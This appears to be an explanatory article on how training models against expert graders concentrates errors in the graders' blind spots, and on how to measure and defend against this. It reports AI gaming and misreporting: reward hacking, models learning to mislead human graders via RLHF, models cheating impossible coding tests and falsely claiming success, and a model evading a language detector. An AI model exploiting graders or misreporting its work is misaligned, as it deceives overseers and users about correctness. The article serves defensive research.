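# Defenses against exploitation of expert grader blind spots

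## How training against expert graders favors the errors they miss

Companies that build AI models pay doctors, lawyers, mathematicians, programmers and other specialists to judge whether the models' answers are correct. Developers use these expert graders' verdicts to compare models and to train the next version of a model to give more answers like the ones the experts approved. This works well as long as the experts are right, but they miss some kinds of mistake far more often than others. Training on their verdicts removes the mistakes they catch and leaves the ones they miss.

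Expert verdicts can shape a model's answers in several ways. In the simplest, the model writes many answers to each question, and the developer trains it further on the ones the expert approved. In reinforcement learning, each approval makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar answers, and each rejection makes it slightly less likely. Because expert time is expensive, developers often use past verdicts to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether an expert would approve a given answer. The reward model can score far more answers than any expert could read, but it imitates the experts' mistaken approvals along with their sound ones and adds mistakes of its own. A developer who does no training, but generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the best score, is still selecting answers based on the experts' verdicts.

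A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes as correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the grader fails. The false acceptance rate is different from the share of approved answers that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a grader passes 20% of the wrong ones, only about 2% of the approved answers will be wrong. Measuring either rate requires a reference check to establish which answers are wrong. This is a slower and stronger judgment of correctness that developers keep out of training.

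A blind spot is a kind of error that a grader reliably fails to catch, and it is a shared blind spot if nearly all the available graders miss it. The expert-edge gap is the set of wrong answers that an expert accepts because the fault lies outside what that expert knows or checks. The false acceptance rate measures the size of this gap. The harm it does depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a model toward answers that the grader approves. A long run of reinforcement learning applies far more pressure than picking the better of two answers. Under enough pressure, even a model that doesn't intend to deceive anyone may end up reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

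### Where experts do not look

Referees mostly don't check every line of a proof, even though mathematics ought to be the easiest field to grade because every line can in principle be checked. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about a hundred technical referee reports. The interviewees said that referees first work out the structure of the argument and then check the places where errors are likely. Referees pay little attention to steps that look like standard technique. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem that the difficulty had to be there. Another had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully but accepted the second part because it was plausible. Referees also tend to read well-known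 authors less closely, at least when those authors stay within their own area.

These habits are sensible because a referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper on average, and they focus that time where a human mathematician is most likely to have slipped. But as Greiffenhagen points out, mistakes may stay undiscovered in the parts that seemed plausible.

Experts can miss an error for years. Voevodsky (2014), in the slides for his talk *Univalent Foundations*, recounts that several groups of mathematicians had studied one of his papers in seminars from 1993 onward and used it in their own work, although a key lemma was false. He discovered this only in 1999 or 2000, when he was lecturing on the material and another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, was taking notes and checking every step. He proved a weaker lemma that served the same purpose, but the episode scared him, and he did not think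 it was an accident. In his view, a technical argument is hardly ever checked in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to verify and looks like arguments known to be correct. This should worry anyone who grades language models, because the models easily produce arguments that look like correct ones, whether or not they hold.

One of Greiffenhagen's editors remarked that the mistakes in a submitted paper have to be hidden somewhere, since at least the author cannot see them. The author has already removed every error they could find, so any that remain are in places that looked fine. Training on expert verdicts similarly filters out the errors the expert can find, over a great many answers, and leaves those the expert misses.

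Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious mistakes in published papers were quite rare. Interviews and anecdotes don't provide rates, however, so estimating them requires experiments.

### The gorilla in the lung scans

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) gave 24 radiologists the familiar task of searching lung CT scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last of five cases. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something in full view because one's attention is on another task.

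Radiologists don't look for gorillas in their work, so the 83% is not an error rate for diagnosis. Other studies come closer to what a grader does. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists screened chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds of the radiologists did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. The review also describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients, on average. The lesions were visible all along, and the difference is most likely due to what the readers were looking for.

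Experts are much better than novices at the task they are doing, but perhaps no better at noticing what falls outside it. In a companion experiment to the gorilla study, 25 people with no medical training did the same task, found fewer nodules, and all missed the gorilla, so the study does not support the conclusion that expertise makes people blind. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 samples with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The odds ratio of 1.33 in the experts' favor has a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with no difference.

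One experiment suggests that expert training can create a blind spot. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), fingerprint analysts and novices compared pairs of prints, and the last print had a large gorilla blended into it to look like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, compared with two of 20 analysts, although the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair and were far more accurate on the matching task overall. Ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, and analysts learn to ignore such variation. With a small gorilla at the edge of the print, the groups did not differ significantly. The samples are small, the analysts were on average about twice as old as the novices, and the difference disappears if one counts only the people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in grading. Experts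 learn which irregularities in their field don't matter, and they may well miss an error that resembles one of those.

### What selection does to the mix of errors

Arithmetic is enough to show how experts with blind spots can lead to a model whose errors are mostly in those blind spots. In a hypothetical case, one expert grades a model that gives four kinds of wrong answers: plain errors that anyone in the field can see, errors that only a specialist in the subfield sees, errors that anyone could find but that take long to check, and errors in blind spots that experts share.

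| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Expert passes | Share of the wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 5% | 17% |
| Specialist | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Slow to check | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Shared blind spot | 5% | 95% | 23% |

The expert's false acceptance rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.20, so the expert catches four wrong answers in five. Suppose the developer keeps only the approved answers and trains a new model that reproduces them, with the wrong ones in the proportions shown in the last column. The same expert grades the new model and is as good as before at catching each kind of error, but the false acceptance rate is now 0.17 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.23 × 0.95, or about 0.53. A second round of selection and training raises the rate to 69% and a third to 78%. With further rounds it approaches 95%, the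 pass rate for the kind of error the expert is worst at catching.

Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that contain a given kind of error, and *p* the rate at which the expert passes them. One round of selection makes each kind's new share proportional to *w* × *p*. The new false acceptance rate then equals the old rate plus the variance of the pass rates (weighted by *w*) divided by the old rate. In the example, that is 0.20 + 0.066/0.20, or about 0.53. If the expert missed a fifth of every kind of error at random, the variance would be zero and selection would leave the rate at 20%. The rate rises because the expert misses some kinds of error more often than others. Two graders with the same average false acceptance rate can therefore end up with very different rates once a model trains against them, and a designer can't predict from the average alone which will do better.

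Training on the expert's verdicts can still be worthwhile. Suppose that half of the original model's answers were wrong and that the expert also wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the expert then approves 450 correct and 101 wrong. A model that reproduces these approved answers is wrong 18% of the time, down from 50%, which is a large improvement for users. The expert's approval also becomes slightly more reliable, since 12% of the new model's approved answers are wrong, compared with 18% of the original model's.

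The expert passes 97 of the new model's 184 wrong answers per thousand, only slightly fewer than the 101 passed before training. Errors in shared blind spots rose from 25 to 43 per thousand, because the expert approves them more readily than correct answers. A developer who measured before training that the expert passes 20% of wrong answers, and still relied on that figure, would expect about 5% of the approved answers to be wrong, but 12% are.

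The example makes the strong assumptions that errors fall into four distinct kinds, that pass rates stay fixed, and that the new model copies the approved mix exactly. Real training could turn out better, because a model that learns sound methods from the approved answers might make fewer errors of every kind, including kinds no expert can see. It could also turn out worse, because reinforcement learning does more than filter a fixed set of answers and can produce errors the original model never made. Only experiments can show which effect is larger. The example still shows that a defense has to lower the high pass rates in the lower rows of the table, since cutting the pass rate for plain errors from 5% to 2% would achieve very little.

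### The argument about AI research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to a case where a missed error could do great harm. It considers a plan under which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Human reviewers then help turn the results into an overall judgment of whether the next, more capable system is safe. The concern applies even if no agent sabotages the work. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about behavior after release. If agents train on human approval for such tasks, the errors left in their work will resemble the ones humans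 miss, and further training could make them even harder to spot. In most sciences a later experiment exposes such mistakes, but in alignment research they may not be exposed until an unsafe system is released.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect trouble, two of which work differently from selection. First, agents may make unfamiliar, or "alien", mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Second, agents produce more work, faster, so there are more errors in total, and reviewers under time pressure catch a smaller share of them. In the four-kind example, selection changes the mix of errors without changing their pass rates. Unfamiliarity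 and volume raise those rates, so their effects would add to that of selection.

Greiffenhagen's referees look hardest at whatever seems suspicious, which would include a truly odd step in an argument, so many alien mistakes are probably easier to see than ordinary ones when a model first makes them. But training on the reviewers' verdicts weeds out the alien mistakes that look strange and keeps the ones that look ordinary, so this advantage shrinks as the training pressure rises.

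The paper cites convincing but false mathematical proofs, agents that oversell unfinished work, and reward hacking. It also cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These observations show that models make such errors and misreport their work. The paper adds that the behavior appears to get worse on harder tasks, but grants that many of the errors are relatively easy to catch at present. Two of its claims rest on argument rather than on any of these observations: that errors gather where reviewers are weakest, and that AI research that has passed review contains more hidden errors than human research that has also passed.

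The selection argument is still a good one, because it assumes little more than uneven pass rates, and the radiology studies give solid grounds for expecting those. The claims about alien mistakes and volume are plausible but have less support. Bowkis and colleagues also say that choosing and training judges more carefully, giving them better interfaces or having them deliberate in a structured way will probably not be enough, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. That is a prediction about the size of an effect, which reasoning alone cannot establish. Measuring it requires training a model on graders' verdicts and using a reference check to compare the graders' false acceptance rate before and after training. Several research groups have now run some form of this experiment.

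## Measuring how many wrong answers pass the experts

As the four-kind example showed, a false acceptance rate measured before training soon goes out of date, so a developer has to test the graders again on the trained model's answers.

### The procedure

1. Choose tasks that have a reference check and keep them out of training. The check might be an answer key that several people settled without time limits, or a large set of software tests.
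2. Save a copy of the model, train the model on the graders' verdicts as planned, and have both versions answer the held-out tasks.
3. Shuffle the answers and give them to the graders without revealing which version wrote which. No grader should see the same task twice.
4. Compute the false acceptance rate for each version on the tasks that both versions got wrong.
5. Repeat the measurement at regular checkpoints during training.

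The fourth step is there because a trained model usually gets more of the easy tasks right, so its remaining wrong answers are on harder tasks. Graders would do worse on those tasks even if the model had learned nothing about persuading them. Comparing the two versions only on tasks both got wrong removes this difference. It also leaves out the tasks only one version got wrong, so the overall false acceptance rate is worth reporting too.

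To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong answers that pass the experts, a developer needs about 290 wrong answers from each version of the model. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and that the two sets of answers are independent. A model that is right 90% of the time has to attempt about 2,900 tasks to produce that many wrong answers. The graders only need to see the wrong answers and a similar number of correct ones. If real errors are too scarce, the developer can plant known ones.

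Errors in the reference check can look like a growing blind spot. Suppose graders pass 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, both before and after training, and the reference check marks 5% of correct answers as wrong. If half of the original model's answers are wrong, the measured false acceptance rate is 23%. If only a tenth of the trained model's answers are wrong, the measured rate is 42%, because many of the passed answers that the reference check marked wrong are correct. Restricting the comparison to tasks that both versions of the model got wrong may make this worse, since tasks with faulty answer keys tend to end up in that group. Evaluators can correct the problem by rechecking every answer that the graders passed and the reference check marked wrong.

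### Measuring a defense

The gap closed by a defense is the percentage by which it reduces the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. The rate with the defense is measured on a model trained against grading that includes it, and the rate without the defense on a model trained against grading that doesn't. The gap closed is zero if the defense makes no difference to the rate, 100% if no wrong answers pass with it, and negative if it raises the rate.

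Testing a defense on the wrong answers at hand, without training anything, can be badly misleading, as the four-kind example shows. Suppose a checklist halves the expert's pass rates for plain and specialist errors, while a software tool cuts the pass rate for errors in shared blind spots from 95% to 50% and changes nothing else.

| | No defense | Checklist | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, original model | 20.3% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
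| Apparent gap closed | – | 23% | 11% |
| False acceptance rate after one round of training | 52.8% | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Gap closed | – | −7% | 22% |
| Wrong answers approved per 1,000 after training | 97 | 83 | 69 |

On the original model, the checklist looks twice as good as the tool. After training, the checklist appears to do harm, because it mostly catches errors that training would have removed anyway, and the remaining errors are more concentrated in the blind spots. The last row assumes, as before, that half of the original answers were wrong and that the expert rejects 10% of correct ones. Under these assumptions, the checklist still does some good, because fewer wrong answers reach users. A developer should therefore report the number of wrong answers approved as well as the gap closed.

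A grader could also close the whole gap by rejecting everything, so the report should include the false rejection rate. Moderate strictness may be acceptable, though. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer written in English, correct or not. Training slowed at first but recovered, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to fool the language detector. The same paper notes that a model learns nothing in a subject where the grader rejects every answer.

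### The first large measurement with human graders

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people grade two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on a reward derived from human verdicts. One model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The reference check for the stories was an answer key that three to five people had settled without time limits, and for the programs it was an average of 34 tests.

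The people who did the measuring took no part in the training. For the stories, the researchers trained the model in separate runs against two reward models. One imitated earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This crude reward agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the graders agreed with one another (0.63).

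The graders were competent but not experts in the relevant sense. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to grade answers about the stories. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering graded the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial that screened out careless graders, and both were paid more for correct verdicts.

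| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each row. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. Graders used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its grader wrote but only 27% of the reference tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%,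 but it was clearly organized and the grader could easily find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it did under the flawed rewards. Anyone repeating the measurement should include this control, because it separates the harm done by flawed grading from changes that any training might produce.

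### What the replication changed

The experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had no way to tell whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

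They then corrected one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced the language model with a newer one, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

This shows that the training could teach the model to answer correctly once it had the necessary information. It doesn't fully explain why the reward hacking disappeared. When Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompts may have been responsible. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human grading, so the false acceptance rate in the corrected setting is unknown.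 Even when a model's accuracy improves to 72%, its remaining errors can be harder to catch.

In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, the original authors said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the story to imitate human judges who lack the time to check a long text, and they noted that popular training software often truncates inputs. They had not prompted or directly rewarded the model for deceiving anyone. This defends the experiment as a study of very poor supervision, but the paper had presented its method as standard and had not mentioned the missing stories. Its human graders could read the story, and a reward model that learns from expert verdicts would normally be given whatever the experts see.

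The human measurements remain valid for those particular models. People who took no part in the training passed more of the wrong answers after it, so persuasive tricks that a model learns from a flawed reward can carry over to human graders. The criticism weakens the programming result least. About a third of the problem descriptions were truncated and the programs had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary training makes wrong answers more likely to pass by default, and the rise of 18 to 24 points is not a sound basis for predicting what will happen when experts grade a properly informed model.

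### Following a grader through training

More recent work replaces human graders with AI ones, which makes measurement at every checkpoint affordable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. An AI grader decided which criteria each answer met. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies, none of them used in training, served as the reference check.

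Every 25 training steps the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited, meaning that it credited them now but had not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate at *t* = Σ *w* · *N*(*t*) · *J*(*t*) / Σ *w* · *N*(*t*)

The sums run over every criterion for every test question. The criterion's weight is *w*. *N*(*t*) is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint *t*, *J*(*t*) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and each is 0 otherwise. If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

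Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. The grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On the medical questions with the weak grader, the rate rose about as much for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

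Testing the graders before training would have understated the difference between them. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, two to four times the strong grader's rate of about 5% in both subjects. Over the course of training, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong grader.

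The exploitation rate is the share of new approvals that are wrong, which is different from a false acceptance rate. It can rise without the grader getting any worse, because the model has run out of real improvements to make. Some new approvals will also be noise, because a grader may credit a borderline criterion at one checkpoint and not at the next. The rise is more convincing because a separate benchmark showed the same turn. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.28. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.32 and stayed there.

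Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the grader gave credit although the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, it treated something the answer had implied or left out as though it were stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic instead of the precise claim. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders. Training strongly shifts the mix of errors in the four-kind example, but this finding is a small piece of evidence against expecting such a shift everywhere. However, the categories are broad and an AI did the sorting, so changes within each category could easily have gone unnoticed.

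These results assume that the panel is correct. The researchers also measured how closely the graders agreed with medical and science experts on other answers. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong training grader scored 80, and the weak one scored 75 to 76. By the experts' standard, the strong grader was about as good as the panel, so its exploitation rate may have been low partly because it shares the panel's mistakes. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

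### When the rubric itself leaves something out

Even the strong grader rewarded answers that were worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models judge answers from before and after the medical training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower for overall quality. Its answers had become nearly three times as long.

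About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a warning to see a doctor, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false statements. A model can score well on such a rubric by adding material, and each added claim may be wrong. The researchers found that length, number of claims and rubric scores rose together, though this doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the decline.

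The reference check used to measure an expert-edge gap must therefore assess the answer as a whole. If it applies the same rubric as the training grader, it can only reveal where the grader misapplied that rubric. A different rubric may not be enough either, because the strong-grader model improved on HealthBench even though judges without a rubric thought its answers had become worse.

### Giving a grader a known fault

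When a grader has many unknown faults, it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by giving an AI grader a known fault. Their environment, CHERRL, computes an ordinary rubric score and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The four features they tested were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. Because CHERRL records the ordinary score and the bonus separately, the researchers can see exactly when the model starts pursuing the bonus.

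They trained a small model with each fault on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. The model learned to exploit the fault in six of the eight settings. On health questions, training with the ordinary score raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began sooner when good answers in early training tended to have the rewarded feature, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with the good work. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. The researchers suspect that in the two settings without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available. A short training run that shows no rise in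 false acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the graders have no exploitable blind spot.

These faults are much simpler than an expert's blind spots. A bonus for certain words is easy to find and exploit, whereas an error that a specialist misses may be hard to produce on purpose. The experiment is most useful as a test of warning systems, because the researchers know when exploitation began. An AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six.

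### When to stop training

Developers can't tell from the training grader's scores when to stop training. In both weak-grader runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found that these scores peaked at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores. The collapse can also be sudden. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a long run in which an AI evaluator's approval kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for incorrect solutions.

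A workable rule is to stop training when approval has risen over two successive checkpoints but the reference score has not, and to keep the checkpoint with the best reference score. Waiting for a second checkpoint avoids stopping because of noise. A rising false acceptance rate is a reason to rely less on the graders' approval, but it is not enough reason to stop, since in the four-kind example the rate rises while the model is still becoming much more accurate. A developer who needs to rely on that approval should also set a limit on the false acceptance rate in advance. Choosing a checkpoint by its reference score can inflate that score, so the final figures should come from a second set of tasks not used in the choice.

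If the reference check is impractical to run at every checkpoint, a measure that needs no outside judge may be able to replace it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. The model's outputs with and without the rubric become more alike as it learns what the rubric requires. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It applies only to grading by rubric, and so far it has been confirmed only against an AI panel.

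Another option is to use a few reference checks to correct the grader during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to other language models, with a fixed AI grader predicting how well each proposal would work. The grader eventually ranked the proposals worse than random. Regularly testing the proposals it rated highest, and showing it the results, largely kept its rankings useful. Top-rated answers are a good place to look for new blind spots, but they are not a fair sample for estimating the false acceptance rate. Any task used to correct the grader can also no longer be used to evaluate it.

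### The missing experiment with experts

A search found no experiment that trained a model on the verdicts of human domain experts and measured the experts' false acceptance rate before and after training. The closest was *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which studies how to make the most of scarce expert feedback but uses a language model as the expert. The paper describes this as a simplification.

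The cost of expert time is probably the main obstacle, and most of it goes to collecting judgments for training. If an expert needs half an hour per answer, grading 290 wrong and 290 correct answers from each of two versions takes 580 hours. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 judgments, which would take more than 4,000 hours at the same pace. A developer who already collects expert verdicts for training has paid for that part and could run the measurement for a fraction of the total cost.

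## Planting known errors to find what experts miss

Developers can find out which errors graders miss without waiting for a model to make them. One group of experts can plant errors in correct answers, and a second group can grade the altered answers without knowing where the errors are. The first group knows what it changed, so the developer needs a reference check only to confirm that the original answers were correct. Planting also shows which kinds of error graders miss, which an average false acceptance rate doesn't show.

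### How to run the exercise

The planters first list the ways an answer in their field can be wrong. For medical answers, the list might include wrong doses, claims that the cited study does not support, and missing warnings about drug interactions. Published checklists, retracted papers and past grading mistakes are good sources of others. They then write several examples of each kind of error, some fairly obvious and some subtle. Each edit has to make the answer wrong and should read like the rest of the answer, so that graders can't spot it by its style.

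An altered answer should contain only one error. If it contains three, a grader who notices one will reject the answer, and the developer won't learn whether the grader would have missed the other two. The developer mixes the altered answers into the graders' ordinary work and asks for a reason with each rejection, because a grader who rejects an answer for the wrong reason has not found the error. Other graders get unaltered copies of the same answers, which shows how often they reject correct work. The developer must also keep the verdicts on planted errors out of the training data. Otherwise, every planted error that a grader approves becomes an example for the model to imitate.

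The results show how often graders catch each kind of error. If they catch 90% of the wrong doses but only 20% of the missing warnings, the developer can train them to look for missing warnings, add a criterion to the rubric, or have a pharmacist read those answers too. The developer can then test whether the change worked by planting a second batch of errors in answers the graders have not seen.

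### What medical reviewers missed

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent the same three papers to the reviewers over the course of the study. On average, reviewers missed about seven in ten of the major errors, finding 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

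The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. A reviewer who finds three errors out of nine may well reject the paper, so the share of errors missed is not a false acceptance rate. But if a model's answer contains only one serious error, a grader who misses it will approve a wrong answer.

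The trial also tested whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a course, some worked through a self-taught package, and a control group did neither. The effects were small. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have found more errors partly because they were stricter.

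A short course therefore looks like a weak way to fix a blind spot, at least on its own. Reminders may be no better. Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods. Changing the grading task may work better. For example, the grading form could require experts to write down how the trial assigned its patients, so that they have to check.

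### What AI reviewers missed

AI reviewers are much cheaper to test than people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review the papers. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings. The errors were of 62 kinds, from statistical mistakes to overstated conclusions. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

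The seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, but no system did. An omission is hard to find because there is no wrong sentence to notice, and the grader has to know what should be there. A rubric can supply that knowledge if whoever writes it thinks of the missing item.

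Litvak needed several attempts to make the errors hard enough. Models found the first set so easily that it could not separate good reviewers from bad ones, and many of the better errors came from deleting text. Litvak checked only some of the errors by hand. The test also did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The systems that found more planted errors did tend to make more comments. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning found 66 of the 100 errors and made 704 comments on the ten papers.

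In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms. They had AI agents plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics, or general matters such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The AI reviewers read one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies with up to four errors each.

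| Share of errors found, astrophysics papers | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

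The first three reviewers have almost the same total, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found more of the numerical errors and fewer of the general ones. Each kind of error has only about 45 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. The rates for citation errors are much too low to be explained by chance. A likely cause is not checking the cited papers, which Claude Code could have downloaded but never did. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to open each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and it found nearly half of the citation errors. It also combines models from three companies, so the required comparison may not explain the whole improvement. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical had no advantage with citations, apparently because the other models already knew that literature.

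For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers. A developer who rejected answers because of such objections would throw away a lot of correct work.

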